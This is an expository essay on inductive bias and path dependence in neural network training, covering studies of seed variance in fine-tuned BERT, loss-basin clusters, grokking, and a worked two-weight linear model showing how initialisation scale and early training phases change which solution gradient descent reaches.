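Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that there is a gap between guessing and gradient descent in at least one setting. The task is to recover a table of numbers with a simple underlying structure (a low-rank matrix) from a few measurements, by writing the table as a product of weight matrices. As the matrices get wider, guessing gets worse until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the measurements, while earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well. Guessing fails because each entry of a very wide product is the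 sum of many small random terms. By the central limit theorem, the entries become independent of one another, so measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. Adding layers, by contrast, improves guessing until it is perfect, because long products of random matrices tend towards low rank.

This theorem does not contradict the results of Mingard and colleagues, although they also relied on very wide networks. In their image networks, similar pictures receive correlated outputs even at infinite width, so the training labels do carry information about new pictures. The strength of the inductive bias from random weights therefore depends on the architecture and the task.

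Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained much of the disagreement. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which mostly supported the volume account, had used far more. To study training sets of intermediate size, Pakman and colleagues used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings produced each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that steers away from combinations it has already visited often, so they did not have to wait for a perfect fit to turn up by chance. The table gives their results for the smallest network. The "random" column shows the most common test accuracy among perfect fits. The last column is the error rate of random drawing divided by that of gradient descent, calculated from their figures.

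| Data | Training pictures | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The accuracy gap in percentage points shrank as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles the earlier results, because the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and volume matters more as data accumulate. The trend had exceptions, and at 600 pictures gradient descent was still ahead in every case. Part of the narrowing is expected when both accuracies approach 100%. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage of gradient descent grew on the digits for all three architectures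 and shrank on the clothing. When each step used a small random batch instead of the full training set, the ratio on the digits fell for one architecture and rose for the other two. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that networks whose weights take only two values are unusual. The experiment makes it plausible that the two accounts describe different regimes, but it does not show that the optimiser's contribution disappears with enough data.

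All this evidence bears only indirectly on the near-optimal set. The researchers compared functions that fit a particular training sample, and many of those functions do badly on the ordinary test. A network that recognises 28.5% of new digits, for example, is not in *F*\*. Developers who face underspecification already have networks that pass the ordinary test and want to know how many of them classify by colour and how many by shape, which the researchers did not measure. In a related point about the volume hypothesis, Pakman and colleagues note that "generalising well" depends on the test one chooses. The setup determines the volume of weights that compute the colour rule, but not whether that rule counts as good.

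### Simplicity needs a stated measure

Researchers often say that training prefers simple functions. Mingard and colleagues, for example, found that the functions a network is likely to compute when its parameters are drawn at random were also simple. They measured complexity by the share of test inputs that have a differently labelled input close by. Theorists often mean Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, which no general method can calculate. Others measure how well a table of the function's outputs compresses.

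These measures can disagree. A one-line program can compute whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but changing any single bit changes the answer, so this rule is as complex as possible by the measure based on nearby inputs. If there are many possible inputs, a function that puts all but 50 arbitrary ones in class 1 is simple by that measure, but its program is longer because it has to list the exceptions.

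Biderman and colleagues point to a similar difficulty with two well-known findings about the order in which networks learn. The first is that networks learn the average features of each class, then how pairs of features vary together, and later more intricate statistics. The second, called spectral bias, is that they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The first finding concerns statistics of the data and the second concerns the shape of the learned function, so neither is a general form of the other, although both sound like a preference for simplicity. Both also describe the order of learning within a run, so inferring which of several fitting solutions the run will end with requires a further argument.

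They also suggest that networks may favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data, and that simple patterns may be more common, either in nature or because of how people collect data. If so, some of the apparent preference for simplicity would come from the composition of the data. One could test this by making a complex pattern common and a simple one rare.

Saying that networks rely on colour because it is simpler than shape explains little without a measure of simplicity. If the measure is the number of English words needed to describe a feature, "blue" and "round" are equally simple. Colour is simpler if the measure is the number of pixels needed, since a single pixel can reveal an object's colour, while recognising its shape means comparing many. The pixel measure is useful if it also predicts which feature networks rely on in other pairs. If it could do so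 from the finished solutions alone, without retracing how training reached them, the preference would be a closed-form bias.

### Strong and weak biases

A bias is strong if nearly every run returns the same solution, and weak if the less favoured solutions also appear regularly. A setup that returns the colour rule in 90% of runs and the shape rule in 10% has a weak bias towards the colour rule. A developer who trained a single network would probably get the colour rule, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the shape rule at least once.

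If training produced the colour rule and the shape rule equally often, it would still be biased, because two other rules fit the same data and never appear. An unbiased setup would return all four rules equally often. It would be the learner in Mitchell's argument, with a tied vote on every new picture.

The strength of a bias also depends on the set of alternatives. In the experiment on odd and even digits, a few tens of functions out of 10³⁰ took 90% of the probability. That is an extremely strong preference, but which of those few tens a network learned still varied from run to run. Gradient descent can produce the same frequencies as random drawing even when individual runs end in different places, just as two fair dice have the same distribution and usually show different numbers. Matching frequencies therefore do not show that training runs converge on essentially the same solution,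 although Hubinger cites the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence of this in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. The functions in question probably differed on only a few of the 100 test pictures of ordinary digits, but the comparison did not measure how much the same networks would differ on unfamiliar inputs.

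## Path dependence: when training history changes the outcome

An inductive bias describes how often each solution appears over many runs. A developer with a single trained network may instead want to know whether it would have turned out differently if training had started from other weights, used the examples in another order or included an extra phase early on. The outcome is path-dependent if such a change would have altered it while the rest of the setup stayed the same.

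### Eight properties under one name

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence broadly as sensitivity to the details of training, then divide it into eight properties, lettered A to H. Some concern circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one piece of its computation. The post lists the properties individually, but they fall into three groups.

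| Group | Property | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | A. Variance across runs | How much do networks from different seeds differ? |
| | B. Sensitivity to small changes in the setup | Would two laboratories with broadly the same method get similar networks? |
| | C. Distinct clusters | Do the networks fall into a few separate types, or spread along a range? |
| Persistence within a run | D. Stability of clusters | Does a run that has entered one type stay there, even after a small nudge to its weights? |
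| | E. Predictive power of the mid-training model | Can one tell halfway through how the network will turn out? |
| | F. Sensitivity to early interventions | Does a change made early in training still matter at the end? |
| | G. Survival of circuits | Do circuits from early training remain in the finished network? |
| Form of the bias | H. Closed-form bias | Can one tell which of two finished solutions is likelier just by inspecting them? |

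Property H concerns whether the inductive bias of training has a closed form. If training always returned the circuit with the fewest connections, one could count the connections in two candidate solutions and predict which one training would return. A closed form could also be more complicated, with a penalty for depth or a bonus for modular design. Without a closed form, one has to work out which circuits the network builds in the first tenth of training, then which it builds in the next tenth given those, and so on. Hebbar and Hubinger consider training that works this way very path-dependent.

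Hebbar and Hubinger warn that the eight properties could vary separately. They group the properties because they suspect, without proof, that they occur together. They also offer two simpler questions: how well does the middle of a run predict its end, and how well does one run predict another? Placing training on a single scale of path dependence assumes that when one kind of prediction gets better, the other gets worse. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether this is true, and some of the experiments below suggest that it often isn't.

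### Where the setup ends and the history begins

Property B involves changing the setup, so it is not path dependence under the narrower definition. Applying that definition requires deciding what the setup includes, which is less obvious than it sounds.

Developers usually train a language model in phases, first pretraining it on a large body of general text and then fine-tuning it for a narrower task. If a researcher starts many fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network, pretraining is part of the setup because all the runs share it. Pretraining counts as part of the training history when the researcher asks whether a different pretraining run would have led to a different fine-tuned network.

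This choice affects how much variation one finds. Suppose a laboratory pretrains ten networks from different seeds and fine-tunes each of them ten times. The variance of any score over the hundred results has two parts:

total variance = average variance among runs that share a pretrained network + variance between the pretrained networks' averages

An experiment that starts every run from the same pretrained network doesn't measure the variance between pretrained networks. That variance can only add to the total, so repeating pretraining for every run should produce more variation, unless runs from the original network happened to vary unusually widely.

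In their survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) say that training has memory if the next change to the weights depends on something beyond the current weights and batch. Most optimisers have memory by this definition because they keep running averages of past gradients. If an optimiser retains 90% of its running average at each step, a gradient's influence halves about every 6.6 steps; at 99.9%, it halves about every 693. They show that if the current state also includes these averages, the state of the random number generator and everything else the program stores, training has no memory by definition, because the next step depends only on that state.

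Training can be path-dependent even when the optimiser stores nothing from earlier steps. Plain gradient descent uses only the current weights and batch, but the weights themselves carry the effects of earlier updates, so two runs that start in different places may finish in different places. The order of the examples can change the weights for a time without changing where they end up. Take a single weight *w* that starts at 0, a step size of 0.1, and two examples with losses (*w* − 1)² and (*w* + 1)². If the example that pulls towards 1 comes first, the weight moves to 0.2 and then to −0.04. In the opposite order, it moves to −0.2 and then to 0.04. If the step size shrinks suitably as training continues, both orders lead to *w* = 0, where the total loss is lowest. Showing that order affects the weights during training is therefore not enough to show that it affects the outcome. Sevetlidis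 and Pavlidis report that the field has no agreed method for attributing differences in outcome to the optimiser's state, the order of the data or the route the weights took.

Some authors use "path dependence" differently. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) calls the effects of weight changes path-dependent because moving the weights in a fixed direction alters the output differently at different points of a training run. This usage concerns differences within a single run, and Honarvar notes that the test does not compare alternative training paths.

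### A brief penalty with a lasting effect

In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one reader was willing to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, because training gives such repeatable results. Another took the other side of the bet and pointed to a small demonstration in which a two-layer network, 500 units wide, learns to separate two classes of points.

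An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss, changes the boundary the network learns between the classes. When the commenter applied the penalty for only about the first 100 steps and then switched it off, the altered boundary lasted for at least 5,000 more steps and did not revert to that of the unpenalised run.

A plausible explanation is that an L1 penalty pushes many weights to zero or very near it. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, a small change to either set alone does not change the network's output. The loss gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and the unit can stay inactive long after the penalty is removed.

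The first reader accepted that interventions like this could probably redirect training, but declined to call it path dependence because the path made practically no difference across ordinary runs. The second reader thought this missed the point. Suppose all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same outcome. Nobody would find the exception by changing the seed, but picking it out takes about 50 bits of selection, or 50 yes-or-no choices, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. A simple nudge early in training might easily supply that many bits.

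The two readers agree about the likely facts and are talking about different quantities. Let *h* and *h*′ be two ordinary histories drawn independently, for example by using two seeds, and let *i*(*h*) be the history *h* with a particular intervention added:

run-to-run variation = probability that *h* and *h*′ give different outcomes

sensitivity to intervention = probability that *h* and *i*(*h*) give different outcomes

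In the imagined case, run-to-run variation is about 2 in 10¹⁵, but sensitivity to the right intervention could be close to 1. Scimeca and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks on shape first. Randomly initialised networks nearly always learned to use colour, but a network that began with the shape rule could keep it.

Sensitivity to an intervention means little unless we know how large the intervention was. Replacing all the weights with those of another trained network would change almost any outcome, so the change would be uninformative. The L1 example is interesting because the penalty lasted only 100 steps, a small part of training. One could also count those steps as part of the setup, like the shape-training phase in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment. The demonstration is weak evidence because it uses toy data, and 5,000 steps do not rule out a later return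 to the usual boundary. It still shows that we cannot infer from agreement between seeds how a network would respond to deliberate changes.

### A hundred runs from one copy of BERT

The evidence for run-to-run variation is much better. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on the same task. The runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

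The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. On held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset they were trained on, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two networks gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, every network got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A network that relies on this will classify "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives results for three kinds of pair in which the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second. On these pairs, a network following the shortcut scores 0% and random guessing scores 50%.

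| Kind of pair | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Sentence with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive read as active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Among 100 BERT networks fine-tuned with different seeds, some appeared to ignore word order completely when tested on swapped subjects and objects, while others did better than chance. Someone who fine-tuned BERT only once could have reached either conclusion. On passives, almost all of the 100 networks failed. A setup can therefore be strongly path-dependent for one behaviour and hardly at all for another.

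McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, places where no small change to the weights reduces it. The minima may not be equally attractive, because a mean of 19% is far below chance, so training clearly favoured the shortcut. The history of each run affected how far the network departed from that shortcut. McCoy and colleagues also conjecture that repeating BERT's pretraining would have produced even more variation, which is likely given the variance formula above.

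Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated whether these networks formed distinct types. For MNLI they used the same networks that McCoy and colleagues had trained, so this part of their work helps to explain the earlier result but does not replicate it. They drew a straight line in weight space between two networks, with weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, and measured the ordinary test loss of the mixtures along it:

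mixed weights = (1 − α) × *θ*₁ + α × *θ*₂, for α between 0 and 1

If two networks each have a loss of 0.4 and averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 0.7, a barrier of 0.3 separates them. If the loss never rises along the straight line between their weights, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five networks that did best on the word-overlap examples in HANS with the five that did worst. The loss stayed low along lines between networks in the same group, but lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier. They then sorted the networks into clusters by the barriers between them, using only the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, and found that a network's cluster predicted its behaviour on HANS. Networks in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Networks in the larger cluster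 took sentence structure into account, but they also used a shortcut, tending to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. The researchers also found separate basins in networks they trained to recognise duplicate questions.

A loss barrier can appear even between two networks that compute the same function, if their units are in a different order. Averaging their weights then combines units that don't correspond. Juneja and colleagues checked for this by searching for the reordering that best matched the units. The search kept the original order, so the basins are probably separate, though it could have missed a better match.

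They also followed the duplicate-question networks through training. Shortcut networks near the edge of their cluster sometimes drifted towards the other one, while those near the centre became more firmly settled. The 100 test scores alone could show only variation, but this result is also evidence for persistence (properties D and E). The evidence is limited because the two MNLI clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy, and outlying networks were extremely rare on a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Juneja and colleagues also stress the contrast with image classifiers, where earlier studies mostly found that all runs reach a single basin once their units are matched up.

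### Grokking and structure shared between runs

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and starts to do well on held-out examples only long after it reaches perfect training accuracy. Power and colleagues first observed this in 2022, on simple arithmetic. Hebbar and Hubinger list such transitions among the possible reasons for low path dependence, because a late solution that replaces the early circuits also removes any differences between runs in those circuits.

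This reasoning holds only if every run makes the transition before training stops and arrives at the same solution. If only some runs have made the transition by then, the finished networks will differ more than they would have without grokking. A late transition is good evidence against persistence within a run, but its implications for variation between runs depend on when training ends.

*Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, compares grokking with steady learning, in which training and test performance improve together. It covers both kinds of learning on three tasks: classifying states of a model of magnetism, adding numbers in modular arithmetic, and recognising handwritten digits. The networks learned the same features either way, but the efficiency with which they encoded those features differed by up to a factor of ten.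 Whether training history changes the outcome therefore depends on whether the outcome of interest is the features or their encoding. If inducing grokking also requires a change in setup, such as a different amount of weight decay, the comparison does not isolate the effect of history.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found a similar split between levels of description. They trained a small language model with 3 million weights four times, each from a different seed. The model had 16 attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text. They perturbed the weights of one head at a time and measured how the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) varied together with the model's overall loss, which gave every token 16 numbers. They then used a program called UMAP to draw a map with tokens that had similar numbers close together.

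The four maps looked very similar. Word endings, numerals and spaces occupied corresponding regions in each, and the maps developed in much the same way during training. But the heads that did a particular job, such as induction, varied from seed to seed. Induction means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, such as predicting "cat" after "the" because "the cat" has already appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that chance determines which heads do which jobs, while the architecture and the data partly determine the overall organisation.

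There were only four runs, and if each had a one-in-four chance of developing a different organisation, all four would still agree 32% of the time. UMAP can also distort distances, as the researchers acknowledge, and they don't know whether the method would reveal much in larger models. More importantly, the maps don't show how the four models would handle unfamiliar inputs. The BERT networks also looked alike until McCoy and colleagues tested them on unusual sentences. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, citing the BERT results, suggested that path dependence is low for loss and moderate to high for specific representations and behaviours. The evidence from these language models fits that description fairly well.

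### Data and model size change how far seeds diverge

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) show that the same architecture can behave consistently or erratically across seeds, depending on its training data. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the right question, and so does moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

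All the training questions fitted both rules. The networks also practised copying statements, and the researchers varied the mix of statements. In some statements, a clause interrupts the main clause (centre embedding), as "who doesn't sing" does in the unicorn sentence. In others, any extra clause comes at the end. The team trained 50 networks from different seeds on each mix, and every network scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

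Accuracy on questions that separated the rules depended heavily on the statements in the training data. Without centre-embedded statements, all 50 networks failed to learn the main-clause rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, most networks learned it. When only some were, some runs settled on 100% accuracy and others on 0%. In many other runs, accuracy on these questions swung up and down throughout training while ordinary accuracy stayed perfect.

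The outcome also depended on how varied the centre-embedded statements were. With fewer than 5 different sentence structures, the networks memorised those structures and could not extend the rule to new ones. With between 5 and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the main-clause rule.

These results are evidence against a single scale of path dependence, because predictability across seeds and predictability within a run can be high or low together, at least in small networks learning an artificial grammar. In the unstable runs, one seed predicts another poorly, and the middle of a run predicts its end poorly. Two such networks may differ simply because training stopped at different points in their swings. With 50 or more structures, both kinds of prediction are good.

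Qin and colleagues also connect this instability with grokking. When the data contain a mixture that supports both rules, a network may follow the first-auxiliary rule for a long time before switching to the main-clause rule. The network learns a rule directly if the data support only that one.

Model size has an equally mixed effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the question task with 80 seeds and a mixture in which 90% of the statements were centre-embedded. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on the separating questions. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks each applied one rule consistently, but the rule varied with the seed.

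In another experiment, using a larger model made the results more consistent across runs. Zhao and colleagues took two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times per size. When the questions made up 10% of the data, the runs with the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two groups. One group scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had not learned to answer in the required format. The other scored 25% or more. All the runs with the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around 25% or above, although runs of this size also split when questions were scarcer.

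Unlike the choice between grammatical rules, the failure to answer in the right format would show up in a test on held-out questions, because multiple-choice questions were part of the training mixture. The split shows that training history affected the outcome, but not that two equally good solutions were available.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the proportion of successes rose gradually as the networks grew. A researcher who trained only one network per size could easily see a failure at one size and a success at the next, and conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

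Even ordinary test scores can vary far more between runs in one setup than in a very similar one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and BERT-large on a paraphrase task. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, the standard deviation was 0.21 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large.

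The degree of path dependence therefore varies with the setup and the behaviour being studied, so the question of whether deep learning is path-dependent has no general answer. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post made much the same argument in 2022, and added that low path dependence is especially hard to establish because this requires showing that two networks behave alike on practically every input.

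### How early differences can last

Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Dodge and colleagues found that starting weights and data order contribute equally to variation in performance. Either can affect the finished network only if something prevents later training from correcting the difference.

One possible cause of path dependence is that features learned early shrink the gradient that would have produced others. The usual loss for a choice between two classes is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the margin by which the network's output favours the correct class. The steepness of this loss is 1 / (1 + e^*m*), and by the chain rule the gradient for every weight contains that factor. The factor is 0.5 at the start, when *m* = 0, and falls to 0.0067 once the network has learned colour well enough to reach a margin of 5 on the training pictures. The weights that might have detected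 shape then receive a signal about 75 times weaker than before.

Hebbar and Hubinger suggest this mechanism as a possibility but give no experiment for it. It leads to path dependence when starting weights or data order decide which feature gets ahead, because runs with different seeds will then diverge. If colour gets ahead in every run, the mechanism produces a strong bias with no variation between seeds. An early lead can also fade. Soudry and colleagues' result on linear classifiers implies that gradient descent eventually approaches the widest-margin line wherever it starts, so a lasting effect requires a more complicated network or a run that stops early.

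Hebbar and Hubinger also suggest that some features are hard to reach because they need several parts, none of which reduces the loss without the others. Gradient descent therefore doesn't push the network toward the first part. Whether a run learns such a feature may depend on which parts it happened to learn already because they helped with something else.

Path dependence also arises when a model's behaviour affects its later training data. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If the left and right routes to a goal are equally good and the system happens to succeed on the left one first, it will take that route more often, collect more rewards there and strengthen the habit further.

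A classic urn problem shows how much the first few steps can matter. An urn contains one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After a red ball on the first draw, the chance of red on the next is 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By the thousandth draw, a single ball shifts the proportion by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the early draws largely determine the result. Reinforcement learning is more complicated, and many methods deliberately make the system keep trying other actions. Without enough exploration, a system might nearly stop trying one action and never discover that it had become the better one.

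A commenter on the post expects this kind of feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence. It arises by default in reinforcement learning and in active learning, where the model influences which examples people label. It does not normally arise when a language model learns to predict a fixed body of text, because the model's predictions do not affect which text comes next. The commenter thought that training on a model's own written reasoning could introduce it, however. The experiments with BERT, question formation and addition all used data that did not depend on the network's behaviour, so they may understate how path-dependent reinforcement learning is.

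### Whether path dependence competes with inductive bias

Hebbar and Hubinger's title, which includes the phrase "path dependence *in* ML inductive biases", suggests that path dependence is a characteristic an inductive bias can have. People sometimes treat the two as rival explanations of what a network learned, where either training favours the solution or that run happened to reach it. McCoy and colleagues come close to this view when they propose stronger inductive biases as a way to reduce variation between runs.

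The title is right about run-to-run variation. The bias *B* is the distribution of solutions over ordinary histories, and run-to-run variation is the spread of that distribution. If training produces the colour rule in 90% of runs and the shape rule in 10%, two random runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). This figure falls towards zero as the bias towards colour gets stronger. McCoy and colleagues' proposal is therefore sound, but a strong bias rules out high run-to-run variation only because the two are opposite ends of the same measure.

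*B* describes only ordinary training histories, so it doesn't show how sensitive training is to intervention. Two setups could both learn the colour rule in every ordinary run, yet a brief early intervention could permanently change the outcome in one and have no lasting effect in the other.

If the 90% and 10% simply reflect how many weight settings compute each rule, the bias has a closed form, because one could predict the frequencies from the finished solutions. The result of any one run would still depend on its seed. Hebbar and Hubinger associate a closed form with low path dependence, but here it coexists with considerable variation between runs.

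The opposite combination is also possible. Networks might always learn colour before shape, which would remove the gradient for shape, while no measure of the finished solutions predicted which feature wins in other cases. The result would then have no closed form, because explaining it would require following the order of learning. Every seed would still give the colour rule. But if the developers used grey pictures for the first thousand steps, the network might learn shape first and keep it when colour returned.

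## A two-weight model in which all three can be calculated

For a model with two weights, one can calculate underspecification, inductive bias and path dependence with pen and paper. The model takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and returns:

prediction = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The model has one training example, the input (2, 1) with the correct answer 2. After training, it is tested on the input (0, 1), for which its prediction is *w*₂. The two numbers in each input stand for colour and shape, which always appear together in training, while only the second is present in the test.

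### A line of perfect solutions

The model fits its training example perfectly whenever 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. The weights (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2) all satisfy this equation and give test predictions of 0, 0.4 and 2. Any test prediction is possible, because for every value of *w*₂ there is a *w*₁ that completes the fit. If the training distribution contains only this example, the line of solutions is the near-optimal set at zero tolerance. Changing the optimiser, starting weights or training history does not alter this set. More data of the same kind would not narrow it, since the input (4, 2) with the answer 4 gives the same equation doubled.

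Geneticists face nearly the same problem, because many genetic variants occur together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using different variants to represent the same correlated clusters. The predictors did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best predictor on the British data would hardly have helped to find one that worked well on the other group.

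### Changing only the bias

Let *r* = 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2 be the model's error, and let the loss be *r*²/2. The slopes of the loss are 2*r* for *w*₁ and *r* for *w*₂, so every step of gradient descent changes *w*₁ by twice as much as *w*₂. If training starts at (0, 0), *w*₁ always equals 2*w*₂. Substituting this into the equation of the line, 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2, gives 5*w*₂ = 2, so training ends at (0.8, 0.4). With a step size of 0.1, the weights go through (0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.35), and the error halves at each step.

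This is the minimum-norm solution. Every other point on the line has the form (0.8 + *k*, 0.4 − 2*k*), and its squared weights add up to 0.8 + 5*k*², which is smallest at *k* = 0. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows more generally that any solution is the minimum-norm one plus a component that doesn't affect the model's outputs on the training inputs, and that gradient descent never adds such a component. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent on a linear model with this kind of loss ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. Provided training converges, the step size and the choice of batches don't change which solution it reaches.

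To get a different bias, write each weight as a square, *w*₁ = *v*₁² and *w*₂ = *v*₂², and train *v*₁ and *v*₂. By the chain rule, their slopes are 4*v*₁*r* and 2*v*₂*r*. Each slope is now proportional to the parameter itself, so training multiplies the weights where it used to add to them. Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, prove this equivalence for infinitely small steps. The logarithm of *w*₁ changes twice as fast as that of *w*₂, so if both weights start at a small value *ε*:

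*w*₁/*ε* = (*w*₂/*ε*)²

Combining this with the equation of the line gives 2*w*₂²/*ε* + *w*₂ = 2. For *ε* = 0.0001, the positive solution is *w*₂ ≈ 0.010, which makes *w*₁ ≈ 0.995. *w*₁ grows about ten-thousandfold while *w*₂ grows about a hundredfold, so *w*₁ accounts for nearly all of the fit.

As *ε* shrinks, the result approaches (1, 0), the sparse solution, which uses as few weights as possible. Its absolute weights sum to 1, the smallest total on the line, compared with 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4) and 2 for (0, 2). The data and the quality of fit have not changed, but the test prediction has fallen from 0.4 to almost zero.

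Squaring the weights changes the bias, but it also removes the solutions beyond (1, 0) and (0, 2), because a square cannot be negative. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* by making each weight the difference of two squares. If all the parameters start at the same value α, both weights start at zero whatever α is. Their formula gives a test prediction of 0.394 for α = 1, 0.097 for α = 0.1 and 0.010 for α = 0.01. The architecture, training example and starting function are the same in all three cases, and only the change in the scale of the starting parameters moves the result from the minimum-norm solution toward the sparse one.

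Woodworth and colleagues' guarantee for the minimum-norm solution requires only a moderately large start, but their guarantee for the sparse solution requires an exponentially small one. For example, if the training input were (1.1, 1) and the answer 1.1, the two weights would grow at nearly the same rate. With simple squares, *ε* would then have to be about 10⁻²² to bring *w*₂ down to 0.01.

The step size also matters when the weights are squares. *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* (2023) points out that the match with multiplicative updates fails for any finite step. In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.01 gives a test prediction of about 0.011 instead of 0.010.

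### Changing only the history

With plain weights that again start at (0, 0), a short phase of training before the main one can change the test prediction. If the early phase uses the input (1, 0) with the answer 1, the loss has a slope only along *w*₁, and the weights move to (1, 0). These weights already fit the main example, so the main phase starts with zero loss and does not change them. The test prediction is 0. If the early phase instead uses the input (0, 1) with the answer 2, the weights move to (0, 2), which also fits the main example, and the test prediction is 2. Both runs start from the same weights and fit the same final data perfectly.

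One could object that (0, 1) is the test input, so the second run has merely remembered an answer. But an early phase that never involves *x*₂ can change the test prediction too. Steps on the main example change *w*₁ by twice as much as *w*₂, so they leave the quantity *m* = *w*₁ − 2*w*₂ exactly as they found it. Solving for the point on the line with a given *m* yields:

final *w*₂ = 0.4 − 0.4*m*

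Early training on (1, 0) with the answer 3 takes the weights to (3, 0), where *m* = 3. The main phase then moves both weights to (1.4, −0.8), which corrects the error on the main example but leaves *m* at 3. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, describe such training as a series of projections in which each phase ends at the solution to the current task that is nearest to where the previous phase stopped.

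The same formula covers random starting weights. From a start at (*a*, *b*), the test prediction ends at 0.4 − 0.4*a* + 0.8*b*. If *a* and *b* are independent with standard deviation *s*, the standard deviation of the test prediction is:

√(0.4² + 0.8²) × *s* ≈ 0.89*s*

With *s* = 0.01 this is about 0.009, so runs barely differ, although the near-optimal set is just as large. An early phase of training could still move the prediction to 0 or 2, as in the argument over the brief L1 penalty.

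*The Order Is The Message* (2026) states that the order of training batches does not affect the final solution when the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys. The loss in this example is convex. Shuffling examples that one predictor can fit would not change the solution, but training in distinct phases does, because the valley has a flat floor and training can stop anywhere along it.

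### Weight decay makes the history fade

Suppose the developers switch on weight decay of 0.1 at the start of the main phase, by adding 0.05(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the loss. Each step now also shrinks both weights by 0.1 times the step size. The main example has no influence on *m*, so nothing opposes its decay. Let *t* be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For small steps:

*m* at time *t* = *m* at the start × e^(−0.1*t*)

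gap between the two test predictions = 2 × e^(−0.1*t*)

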